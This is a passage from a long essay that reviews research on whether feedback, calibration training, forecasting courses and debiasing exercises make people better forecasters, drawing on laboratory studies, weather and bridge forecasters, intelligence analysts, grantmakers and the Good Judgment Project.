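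In 2022 Haddara and Rahnev also reported that feedback on simple visual judgments reduced people's biases but did not make them more sensitive to what they were seeing or to whether they had judged it correctly.

Some evidence suggests that feedback does more than teach people to say lower numbers. In Subbotin's experiment, people who were underconfident about easy questions became less so after feedback, so feedback can also raise confidence. Koriat and colleagues point out that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training did not help on some questions that used the same scale. It should have helped on all of them if people had only learned to translate their feelings into lower numbers, which suggests that more than translation was involved. Koriat and colleagues also improved calibration without feedback, by having people list reasons for and against each answer.

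People probably learn from calibration feedback how far to raise or lower their confidence on one kind of question. They don't seem to learn which of their answers to doubt, and that is what someone who admits a reasoning error is trying to learn.

### Carrying the lesson to other subjects

Calibration training transfers poorly to other kinds of questions, as we would expect if what people learn is specific to the kind they practiced. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people on as many as 2,200 judgments and found modest gains on several related tasks and none on two others.

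Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum engineering school. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, by giving ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer. Twenty-five then received a document that showed their results and advised them to widen their ranges. On the next general-knowledge test, the share of their ranges that contained the answer rose from 42% to 59%, while the other participants showed no significant change.

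Participants then answered questions about petroleum engineering. The trained group's ranges contained the answer 50% of the time. The group had kept about half of its improvement over its own starting point, but it did about the same as the untrained group. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that participants failed to recognise that the lesson applied to their own field.

The study has flaws that could hide a real effect. In the untrained group, 72% had previously learned about calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group, and the researchers moved two people into the untrained group because they had failed a quiz on the document. But the earlier teaching also gives a reason to doubt that training helps, because more than half of all participants had taken a course that covered calibration, and both groups were still badly overconfident on every test.

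*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2024) reports a more hopeful result. In the study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes with the more challenging version of the app's training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The training was general and the forecasts were about real events, so the improvement transferred in the way a forecaster needs. The paper calls the study exploratory, and because it compared students matched on recorded characteristics, unrecorded differences could have affected the result.

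The short time involved fits the older experiments and what enthusiasts report. The blog post *Takeaways from calibration training* describes answering about 250 practice questions and making about 100 predictions about everyday events, and concludes that learning to be calibrated is not that hard.

### How often should feedback come?

None of these experiments tests the advice to correct oneself often and a little at a time. To test it, researchers would have to vary how often people get feedback while keeping the total amount the same, but eleven sessions of feedback differ from three in both frequency and amount.

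Niu and Harvey came closest to testing this question. They showed people past inflation figures from 20 unnamed countries and had them forecast the next one. In the first experiment, some people learned the true figure after every forecast and others never did. Those who learned it became less overconfident and less prone to forecast too high, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. That suggests they had learned something rather than just tried harder because they expected to see their results.

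In the second experiment, Niu and Harvey varied how often people saw the true figure after making a forecast. Some saw it every time, some every other time, and others less often. More frequent feedback was no better, apparently because people had already learned whether they tended to forecast too high or too low.

Feedback after every forecast also made people's forecasts more erratic. The extra random error canceled out the benefit of the smaller bias, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve. People seem to have treated each result as a lesson, even though much of it was due to chance.

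People who got feedback less often also got less of it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of frequency and amount. A cleaner design would give two groups the same 200 forecasts and the same results, but one group would see them in ten batches of 20 and the other in a single batch at the end. Both groups would then forecast a new set of questions. The group with small batches would have more chances to adjust but much worse information each time, since luck alone typically moves the measured overconfidence in a batch of 20 by about ten percentage points. Someone who corrected fully after each batch would mostly be reacting to luck, unless she pooled each new batch with all the earlier ones before adjusting.

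## Professions that get fast feedback and professions that do not

How long a forecaster must wait for enough results to judge her calibration depends largely on her job. Suppose 70% of her 80% forecasts come true. Even if she were well calibrated, luck would typically move the hit rate in a batch of n forecasts away from 80% by √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), or 0.4 / √n. This is the standard error, and statisticians often treat a gap of two standard errors as too large to blame on luck. A 10-point gap reaches that size when n is 64. Someone who resolves five 80% forecasts a year needs almost 13 years to collect 64, while someone who resolves two a day needs about a month.

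In practice, 64 forecasts are too few. Her hit rate in a batch of that size will land above 70% about as often as below it, so she would miss the problem about half the time. For an 80% chance of noticing it, she needs about 140 forecasts, which would take 28 years at the slower pace and ten weeks at the faster one.

Slight overconfidence takes much longer to detect than severe overconfidence, because halving the gap between a forecaster's confidence and her accuracy quadruples the number of forecasts she needs. A 20-point gap reaches two standard errors after 16 forecasts, and a 5-point gap after 256. At five forecasts a year, she could discover the larger gap within a few years, but would need half a century to discover the smaller one.

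This is the strongest statistical argument for frequency, but it applies only when many separate questions resolve. Revising one forecast forty times still produces only one outcome, and recording mistakes doesn't make outcomes arrive sooner. The log-keeper could add questions that resolve quickly, such as whether the council will pass a motion next week. She would learn about her calibration on council votes much faster, though the poor transfer in laboratory training suggests the lesson might not carry over to court rulings.

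### Rain and cards

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who get plenty of feedback. The US National Weather Service has published the chance of rain nationwide since 1965, according to Murphy and Winkler's *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). A forecaster who works 200 shifts a year and gives the chance of rain for three periods on each shift makes 600 forecasts a year, and learns the outcomes of most of them within a day or two.

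Weather forecasters have a very good record. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported on routine and experimental forecasting programmes in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. In their best-known data, nearly 25,000 forecasts from Chicago, it rained about as often as forecast at almost every level of probability.

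*Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974) describes an experiment in which forecasters gave a range for the day's highest or lowest temperature and a probability that the real figure would fall inside it. The temperature result is the more surprising one because people are usually bad at this. The Canadian analysts who took a calibration course, for example, began with ranges that were far too narrow.

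The American forecasters had years of practice, so their record doesn't show how they became good. Murphy and Harald Daan studied how forecasters improve in an experiment at Zierikzee, in the Netherlands, which Murphy (1985) summarised in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*. The forecasters' probabilities were better in the second year, after they had received feedback on the first. But they also had another year of practice by then, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practice.

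Bridge players get their results even faster. Before playing each hand, one side commits to winning a certain number of tricks, called the contract, and a few minutes later everyone knows whether it succeeded. In a 1987 study, Gideon Keren asked players for the probability that each contract would succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, but the amateurs were overconfident.

The amateurs also saw the result of every hand within minutes, so fast feedback was not enough to calibrate them. The experts had probably played far more hands, but they may also have had more talent or studied the odds of different card distributions. Keren's comparison can't show which of these mattered most.

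### Misleading feedback

People can also learn the wrong thing from fast feedback. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and accurate, from "wicked" ones, where it is late, missing or misleading. He retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York doctor famous for predicting typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease he predicted. Each new case made him more confident in his predictions.

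Missing feedback is a more ordinary problem in medicine. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, point out that doctors whose patients recover are unlikely to question their forecasts. If a doctor thinks a cough is probably pneumonia, prescribes antibiotics and sees the patient get better, she learns almost nothing about whether it was pneumonia.

Researchers can collect feedback that a profession lacks. In a 1981 study, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead had doctors estimate the probability of pneumonia in about 1,500 patients with coughs, all of whom then had chest X-rays. Pneumonia was far rarer than the doctors' estimates implied. Some of that gap may reflect caution, because missing a case of pneumonia does more harm than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, and doctors may have raised their estimates accordingly.

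In a 2009 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and she has to have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor sign that her intuition is sound. The two were surprised by how much they agreed, since Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly.

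Their first condition limits how much frequent feedback can help. Someone who predicts whether a share price will rise tomorrow gets an unambiguous answer every day, but there may be no reliable cues for her to learn. Mayoral elections, one of the log-keeper's subjects, do have some regularities, such as the advantage of sitting mayors, but she sees only a few results a year. She can learn those regularities far faster from historical records than by waiting for her own forecasts to resolve.

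### Analysts without a scorecard

Intelligence analysis looks like what Hogarth calls a wicked learning environment. Its outcomes are often slow to appear or ambiguous, and most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). One might therefore expect analysts to be badly calibrated.

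Mandel and Barnes found that 15 Canadian analysts were not overconfident as a group. The analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa for the government's strategic intelligence unit between 2005 and 2011, and the internal versions of their reports included forecast probabilities as numbers out of ten. Outside experts determined what had happened, which left 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes.

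About 94% of these forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The analysts' average Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better, was 0.148 (0.032 for calibration error, minus 0.364 for discrimination, plus 0.480 for uncertainty). This average left out vague forecasts with unclear outcomes. When Mandel and Barnes included them with partial scores, the average rose only to 0.180.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes calculate that the best simple correction would raise a 75% forecast to 90% and lower a 25% forecast to 10%. It cut the typical gap between forecast and hit rate from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6, and would have improved the Brier score by nearly a fifth. But they tested the correction on the same forecasts they derived it from, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it. It would also turn every 90% forecast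 into 100%, which a minister might take as a guarantee.

Easy questions could explain both the analysts' accuracy and their underconfidence. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, which would be safe to say of most pairs of countries. An article about the study in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, calls the underconfidence unsurprising because it is hard to be overconfident when one is usually right. But the analysts were more underconfident on the harder questions, which that explanation doesn't predict. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a larger follow-up, again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence, and found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the skill.

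Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability partly took the place of feedback. An analyst had to defend each forecast to a manager, and usually consulted other experts and officials while drafting it. Mandel and Barnes describe the forecasts as products of the organisation more than of one person. The analysts were also most cautious on the topics that mattered most to policymakers, as one would expect if they feared having to explain a mistake.

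A sceptical manager can find a reasoning error, such as a missing base rate, on the day the analyst makes it. The outcome may take a year to arrive and may not reveal the error even then. In professions where results come slowly, criticism of a person's reasoning may therefore be more useful than feedback on results. But criticism alone doesn't show whether the critic is right. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, which argues for scoring intelligence forecasts, says that experts in other complex fields who assess themselves only by critical review often draw lessons that measurement shows to be wrong.

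Senior analysts' forecasts in the study would correctly rank an event that happened above one that didn't about 95% of the time, compared with about 91% for junior analysts. Yet the seniors were just as underconfident as the juniors. Without having their forecasts scored, they seem to have learned about the Middle East and Africa from experience, but not how much they knew. However, only two analysts moved from junior to senior during the study, so the difference in ranking accuracy may partly reflect who stayed in the job.

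### Small changes to sales forecasts

Demand planners, who estimate how much of each product a company will sell, find out actual sales every month. In many companies a computer produces the first forecast and a planner adjusts it. The 2009 supply-chain study by Robert Fildes and three co-authors covered more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. Overall, the planners' changes improved accuracy at three of the four, though small adjustments tended to reduce accuracy and larger ones to improve it.

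One explanation is that planners make large changes when they have information missing from the computer's forecast, such as a coming promotion or the loss of a big customer. They may make small ones because they see a pattern in random ups and downs. Upward changes also helped much less often than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which the researchers took as a sign of optimism.

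The effects of small changes are also hard to detect in monthly results. Suppose the computer forecasts sales of 1,000 units and typically misses by 200. If a planner habitually adds 20 units for no good reason, she needs (2 × 200 / 20)² = 400 months of sales to see the harm at two standard errors. A habit of adding 200 units would show up in four months. She could detect the 20-unit habit much sooner by pooling hundreds of products, but only if somebody keeps the original forecasts and does the calculation.

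The planners were adjusting a machine's forecasts, not their own, but the study is still a strong counterexample to the idea that making frequent small corrections and getting frequent feedback produces skill.

### A funder that scores itself

Philanthropic funders get slow feedback, which Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, has tried to collect systematically. According to its page *Internal Forecasts*, it began recording numerical forecasts about its decisions in early 2016 so that it could later check their accuracy. Staff who recommend a grant can attach predictions to it, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in at least two more European countries by a given date. They later mark each prediction true or false, and a dashboard plots each person's calibration.

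Open Philanthropy's latest published results appear to be in Prieto's (2022) *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and had scored 743 of them as true or false, or about 120 a year for the whole organisation. If twenty people had shared the scored predictions equally, each would have had about six results a year, spread across the range of probabilities.

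The average Brier score was 0.434 on the 0 to 2 scale, against 0.5 for saying 50% every time. Discrimination was 0.074 out of a possible 0.5, which leaves a calibration error of only about 0.008, so perfect calibration would have improved the organisation's score by less than 2%. The dashboard gives staff feedback on their calibration, where the group as a whole needs it least, though Prieto notes that calibration varied a great deal from person to person.

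Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the organisation's internal guide to forecasting, suspects that discrimination lags because it requires gathering evidence on each question, and most of the staff's forecasts took seconds or minutes. Prieto was unsure whether spending longer would be worth it, given grantmakers' other work.

The one clear fault was at the top of the scale, where events that staff had considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight such predictions, but the fault is large enough to show even in a sample that small. If five of the eight events happened, a calibrated person who gave each a 95% chance would see five or fewer happen less than once in a hundred tries.

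Some of the feedback is less than kind, in Hogarth's sense. The person who made a prediction usually also decides whether it came true. Forecasters can also help make some predictions come true because they concern their own future choices, such as an 80% chance that the organisation will want to renew the grant. Staff had also left 487 predictions unscored after they came due, mostly because they were waiting to see whether to renew the grant, and these may differ from the scored ones.

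Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, says its grantmakers still make forecasts to test and refine their judgment. Prieto's analysis combines all the years into one score, so it can't show whether the practice has made anyone better at forecasting.

For years GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends grants to cost-effective charities, checked its predictions one at a time. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes what it found when it pooled them, with results for 198 of 660 forecasts. The forecasts were slightly overconfident, as unlikely events happened a little more often than predicted and likely events a little less often. For instance, events given a 10% to 20% chance had an average forecast of 17% but happened 25% of the time.

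GiveWell's staff say they learned more from a different problem: they and the organisations they fund were often too optimistic about timelines. In January 2022 they gave a 60% chance that their estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. By then they didn't have enough new data to update the estimate, so they couldn't score the forecast. A single delay like this looks like bad luck, and the staff saw the pattern only after making many forecasts.

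### Differences other than feedback

Comparing these groups does not show that fast feedback produces calibration, because they also differ in what they predict and in how their members are selected. Rain is common and follows physical patterns that forecasters can measure, while coups are rare and each has its own causes. A bridge player who misjudges contracts loses and may never reach an expert table, whereas a doctor who overestimates pneumonia can have a long career.

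Tools and incentives matter too. By 1984 the US weather service was producing statistical probability forecasts for many variables, so its forecasters could start from a well-calibrated number. Bill Flack had no such number when he forecast whether polonium would be found in Arafat's remains. A forecaster whose employer publishes her probabilities every day also has reasons to be accurate that a sales planner lacks, since the planner may suffer more for empty shelves than for a full warehouse.

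A better test would compare people within one profession and vary only the timing of their feedback. For example, a weather service could give half its trainees their calibration charts every week and the other half the same charts once a year.

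## Randomised trials of forecasting and debiasing courses

The Good Judgment Project tested a short forecasting course by randomly assigning about half of its volunteers to take it and then scoring all the volunteers on the same questions about world politics.

### Four seasons of trials

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two seasons of the tournament. In the first, some people took a 45-minute course on probability, others took one of the same length on scenarios, and the rest took neither. The probability course taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to beware of overconfidence. The scenario course taught them to imagine more possible futures and to check that their probabilities for rival outcomes didn't add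 up to more than 100%. The project kept the probability course, which later grew to about an hour.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) follows the forecasters who worked alone through all four seasons. The table compares the Brier scores, on the 0 to 2 scale, of those who took the probability course and those who took no course.

| Season | People without / with the course | Brier score without / with | Improvement |
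|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 152 / 119 | 0.42 / 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 194 / 205 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 116 / 97 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 / 102 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 7% |

Atanasov and colleagues put the usual gain at 8% to 10%, which is about the average of these four figures. That is a good gain for an hour of training, but people's scores vary a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, a trained forecaster picked at random would have beaten an untrained one about 66% of the time in the second season and 58% of the time in the fourth.

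Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions, which partly undoes the random assignment. In the first season, the tournament's groups began with an average of about 177 people. Among those working alone, 152 untrained forecasters passed the threshold, compared with only 119 who had taken the probability course. If the least keen people in the trained group dropped out, the rest would have scored well whatever the course had taught them. But dropout probably accounts for little of the gain, because Mellers and colleagues scored almost everyone and still found that the course helped, and in the second season nearly all the solo forecasters passed the threshold.

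Any course might have done some good. The untrained forecasters got no other lesson, and in the first season solo forecasters gained 11% from the scenario course, about the same as from the probability course. Both courses may have been sound, or some of the gain may come from spending 45 minutes thinking about how one forecasts. But the probability course did better than the scenario course once Mellers and colleagues included people who worked in teams or saw other people's forecasts. Trained people also don't seem to have worked harder. In the last season they spent 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and writing out their reasons, compared with 4.1 hours for the untrained, a difference small enough to be chance.

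Mellers and colleagues also partly address Schuler and colleagues' concern that training merely delays people's first forecasts. They adjusted for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts each person made per question, and the course was still associated with better scores.

### CHAMPS KNOW

From the third season, the course followed a checklist called CHAMPS KNOW. CHAMPS covers reasoning about probability and KNOW covers politics. In the fourth season, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick a box for each practice they had used. Chang and colleagues then scored the forecasts ticked for each practice. The scores below use the paper's own standardised scale, where lower is better.

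| Letter | Practice | Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes (how often similar events happen) | 580 | 0.17 |
| H | Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| A | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| M | Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| P | Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| S | Select the right questions to answer | 330 | 0.26 |
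| K | Know the power players and their preferences | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| N | Norms and protocols of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| O | Other perspectives should inform forecasts | 531 | 0.63 |
| W | Wildcards, accidents and black swans (rare, extreme events) | 400 | 0.40 |

Explanations with no box ticked averaged 0.37, and those of untrained forecasters averaged 0.49. When Chang and colleagues tested all ten practices together, only comparison classes were clearly associated with better forecasts. Post-mortems and other perspectives were associated with worse ones, and updating showed no relationship with accuracy (p = 0.95).

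These results are correlational, because forecasters chose which boxes to tick. A person who ticks C may be a better forecaster in general, or may be answering a question for which a good comparison class is easy to find. The test also overstates how certain the differences are, because it treats each explanation as independent even though one person could have written dozens of them. Chang and colleagues warn against concluding that comparison classes alone explain the better forecasts.

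Still, the best-supported item on the checklist is a reminder to take the step the log-keeper skipped with the mayor. She can follow it without a record of past mistakes, as long as she remembers it on the day she makes the forecast.

### The missing post-mortems

The letter P, for post-mortem, matters most to the argument about admitting errors because it covered reviewing past forecasts to work out what went wrong. It also has the least evidence. Trained forecasters cited a post-mortem in 88 of 6,714 explanations, or about one in 76. The poor average score of those forecasts doesn't count against the practice, since people usually hold a post-mortem after a forecast has gone badly, as Chang and colleagues point out.

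Forecasters may have done more post-mortems than were counted, because the tick boxes came with forecasts and anyone who reviewed a question after it had closed had no box to tick. The tournament therefore left almost no record of the practice, so nobody can use these data to tell whether it worked.

The P in the course's acronym stood for "predictable biases" in the first two seasons and "post-mortems" from the third. The course improved scores by 10% and 12% before the change and by 6% and 7% after it. These results don't show that post-mortems made the course less effective, because the project rewrote much of the course at the same time, adding the whole KNOW section. In the third season it also took in forecasters from rival teams in the same government programme, who already had practice.

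One question from the first season shows how a post-mortem can go wrong. It asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. Mellers and colleagues say their best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such a deadly confrontation had happened in any four months, and lowered their forecasts over time. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, surprising everyone. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, equivalent to forecasting 15% throughout, and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, equivalent to 19%.

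The people who took the course did worse, apparently because they did what it taught them. The better conclusion is that they should change nothing, even though they scored 1.44. A reviewer who took the score as proof of a fault would instead conclude that they should trust base rates less.

### Years of scores without a course

The untrained groups are also useful evidence because they received regular feedback. According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), the project calculated Brier scores for all participants, trained or not, after the first ten questions closed. It updated the scores whenever another question closed and ranked participants on a leaderboard. An untrained volunteer who stayed for several seasons therefore had a growing record of scored forecasts and could draw lessons from it, as the log-keeper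 can.

Experience seems to have helped these forecasters very little. In the second season, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans of the first season both had an average score of 0.39. In the third, the newcomers did better, averaging 0.33 against the veterans' 0.36 (lower is better), although some of the newcomers came from rival teams. Chang and colleagues found no significant benefit from having taken part before. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts and found no significant difference in calibration between people with one, two and three years in the tournament.

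The comparison is slightly unfair to the veterans, because each year the project promoted its top 2% to the superforecaster teams. Removing them would worsen a group's average by only about 0.004. Chance is a bigger problem, because the second season had only 46 untrained newcomers. Chance would typically move the gap between the two groups by about 0.014, so experience could have improved scores by 3% or 4% without being detected.

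An hour of teaching, then, probably helped more than a year of scores alone. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists fifteen things that go with good forecasting, ordered by importance and by confidence in the evidence. The one-hour course is seventh and practice is last. However, nobody asked the untrained veterans to review their mistakes, and we don't know how many did. Their results are therefore evidence against learning from scores, but only indirect evidence against learning by writing down mistakes.

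Chang and colleagues do credit "targeted practice", which is essentially update frequency. The course raised it in every season, from 1.35 to 1.58 in the first. Trained people made slightly fewer forecasts in total, so they answered fewer questions and returned to them more often. But the name is misleading, because a forecaster who scores better by returning often to one question hasn't necessarily learned anything she could use on the next.

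### Did the course work through smaller updates?

Atanasov and colleagues found that trained forecasters made updates that were 12% smaller on average (p = 0.012). They also updated 15% more often, though this difference could more easily be chance (p = 0.075). The course materials covered base rates, combining information from several sources and responding to new information, but did not tell forecasters to make small updates.

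The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the course's benefit came through these changes. Taking the course was associated with updates 0.22 standard deviations smaller, and among people with the same training, updates one standard deviation smaller were associated with scores 0.13 standard deviations better. Multiplying these gives 0.029, which is 29% of the course's total effect of 0.10. For update frequency, the corresponding numbers are 0.16 and 0.10, and the share is 17%. The 95% intervals are wide, from 9% to 55% for size and from −2% to 35% for frequency, so frequency may have contributed nothing.

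Only one of the two numbers in each product comes from a randomised comparison. The project assigned the course at random, so the course probably did make people's updates smaller. The 0.13 instead comes from comparing people who made small updates with people who made large ones, and those people differ in other ways, including fluid intelligence.

The course could produce the same 29% even if small updates did not improve forecasts. In the central bank example, the forecaster who opened at 15% scored better and made a smaller update than the one who opened at 50%. If the first forecaster opened lower because the course had taught her to look up the base rate, a mediation analysis would attribute part of her better score to the smaller update, even though all of it came from the base rate. Atanasov and colleagues suggest this as one way the course may have worked.

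Mellers and colleagues scored solo forecasters separately for the first and last weeks of each question, and the results weakly support that reading. In the first season, the probability course improved scores from 0.44 to 0.40 in the first week and from 0.31 to 0.29 in the last. In the second season, it improved them from 0.46 to 0.42 in the first week and from 0.26 to 0.24 in the last. The gain appeared in the first week, when few people had updated their forecasts. If the course had worked mainly by teaching people to follow the news, the gap should have grown as the news came in. Among people working in teams in the second season, however, those without the course did slightly better in the first week.

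Another weakness is that the analysis included only people who had updated on at least ten questions. The course may have made people more likely to update, so it may also have affected who was included. The two groups may therefore no longer be comparable.

A trial of updating habits would have to assign forecasters to those habits. Tournament organisers could remind half the forecasters every Monday to revisit their open questions and send the others no reminder. They could also tell some people to move no more than five points at a time, but there is little reason to expect that to help, since shrinking everyone's updates worsened their scores in the simulation.

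### Less overconfidence, less noise

Moore and colleagues measured the course's effect on confidence over the first three seasons. For each forecast, they took the outcome the forecaster thought most likely and compared the probability she gave it with how often such outcomes happened.

| Group | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no course | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
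| Alone, with course | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, no course | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, with course | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

The course halved overconfidence among people working alone. Their confidence fell by 1.4 points and their accuracy rose by 0.8, so more than half of the improvement came from stating lower confidence, as in the laboratory. The course included a small amount of laboratory training, a quiz in which people stated their confidence in each answer and then learned how they had done.

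Moore and colleagues expected that the course's effect might wear off over the nine months of a season, but they found no sign that it did. They think regular scores may have helped forecasters retain what they had learned. If so, feedback may help people keep a skill that it doesn't teach them. They also allow that learning from experience could have offset some fading of the course's effect, and they say they don't know which part of the course helped.

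Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, tried to find out what kind of improvement it was by separating three things that determine a forecaster's accuracy. In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. The Brier scores in the table follow from this example.

| What the forecaster does | Forecast | Average Brier score |
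|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.375 |
| Also sees the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |
| Believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time (bias) | Always 36% | 0.399 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and takes it for the first (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.500 |

The informed forecaster and the noisy one state the same numbers equally often, but only the informed forecaster's numbers move with the outcome. Real forecasts mix information, noise and bias. The researchers estimate how much of each a group has from how its forecasts vary across many questions and how closely that variation tracks what happened. They have to assume that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, since people who did would correct for them.

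Satopää and his colleagues found that the course helped mainly by reducing noise, as did working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together. This surprised them, because the course was meant to reduce biases. Commoncog quotes Satopää as saying, before the paper came out, that all three methods reduced noise but only teamwork reduced bias, and that the course did not add information. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog post on the published paper, describes the course's effect on noise as small but present however far ahead people were forecasting.

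The apparent conflict with Moore and colleagues is mostly one of vocabulary. Overconfidence is usually called a bias, but in Satopää and colleagues' model, bias means leaning towards "yes" or towards "no" over many questions. If a forecaster says 90% when she should say 75%, and 10% when she should say 25%, her forecasts are too extreme but lean neither way, so the model counts the excess as noise.

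Less noise would also explain the smaller updates. The forecaster who sees an unrelated toss moves from 25% to 0% or 50%, an unwarranted update of 25 points. A course that teaches people to start from a base rate and average several estimates would prevent some of these updates without mentioning their size.

Noise is hard to correct by keeping a log of mistakes. A forecaster who tends to overrate challengers will repeatedly record that her estimates were too high, and she can adjust for that. If her estimates depend on which article she read that morning, she will record some as too high and others as too low, and she could easily treat each as a separate mistake with its own lesson. A routine such as making each estimate twice on different days and averaging the two can reduce noise, and she could adopt it without diagnosing any mistakes.

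### Arguing against one's own answer

Psychologists had been trying to reduce errors of judgement, a practice they call debiasing, long before the tournament. One of the simplest methods is to have people consider arguments against their estimate before they settle on it.

Koriat and colleagues had 68 people answer ten general-knowledge questions and give a probability that each answer was right. For the next ten, the participants had to write down every reason they could think of for and against both possible answers before choosing. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, as people became slightly less confident and got more answers right (67% compared with 63%). The average Brier score improved from 0.492 to 0.418 on the 0 to 2 scale. The participants received no feedback, yet the improvement was about as large as the one Lichtenstein and Fischhoff got from eleven sessions of feedback.

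A second experiment tested which part mattered by having people choose an answer and then write one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each.

| What people wrote | Usual overconfidence | Overconfidence after writing |
|---|---|---|
| One reason for | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One reason against | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Calibration improved by more than chance could easily explain only when people wrote a reason against their answer. Writing a reason in favour made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of one. The effect was modest. The task was also surprisingly hard, and the researchers had to drop 11 people from the "against" group because they kept writing reasons in favour.

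Their first experiment also shows a limit of the exercise. People rated the strength of each reason, and their confidence correlated strongly with the strength of the best reason for their answer (0.66, using the first reason they listed) but not with the strength of the reasons against it. So although the exercise lowered confidence overall, strong objections lowered it no more than weak ones. Calibration feedback did not correct this.

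In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a related technique on people with strong views about the death penalty, who read studies with conflicting results. Readers told to be fair and objective still judged the study that supported their view to be the better one. This bias was smaller when readers were told to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. Koriat and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that working harder does little good unless the extra effort goes into finding reasons against one's view.

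This is a kind of self-criticism, since someone who finds a good objection may have to concede that her first thought was wrong. But she does it before committing to the forecast, without losing public standing, waiting for an outcome or keeping a log.

### Games, videos and a business case

Most debiasing experiments test people minutes after the lesson, so they don't show whether the effect lasts. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested participants immediately after training and again at least two months later. Some had played a computer game that put them in situations where people often show a particular bias, gave them feedback and let them practise. Others had watched a video explaining the same biases. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% at the later test, while the videos reduced it by at least 19% both times.

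The comparison between game and video comes closer than anything in the tournament to testing correction of one's own errors, because the players learned about their own mistakes while the viewers learned about other people's. The players did better, but the game differed from the video in many ways besides feedback, and the players got their corrections in one sitting. The tests also measured biases with questionnaires, and people who learn to spot a trap in a questionnaire may not spot it in a news story.

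Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether a debiasing game improved decisions outside the laboratory. Graduate business students played the game either before or after working on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that the two were connected. Those who had already played were less likely to choose the worse option, which fitted the first impression the case gave. The result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about forecasting because each student made only one decision, and course timetables rather than random assignment determined who played first.

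Johan Korteling and two co-authors reviewed the research on debiasing in 2021. They found only 12 studies that had adequately tested whether its effects last at least two weeks, and only one that tested whether they transfer to a different kind of task. The effects of games tended to last, and games worked better than videos. But the reviewers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that any of these methods substantially improves real-life decisions. The forecasting course has better evidence of both lasting effects and transfer, since its effects lasted for months and appeared on hundreds of real questions nobody had practised on.

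### What a trial of self-correction would need

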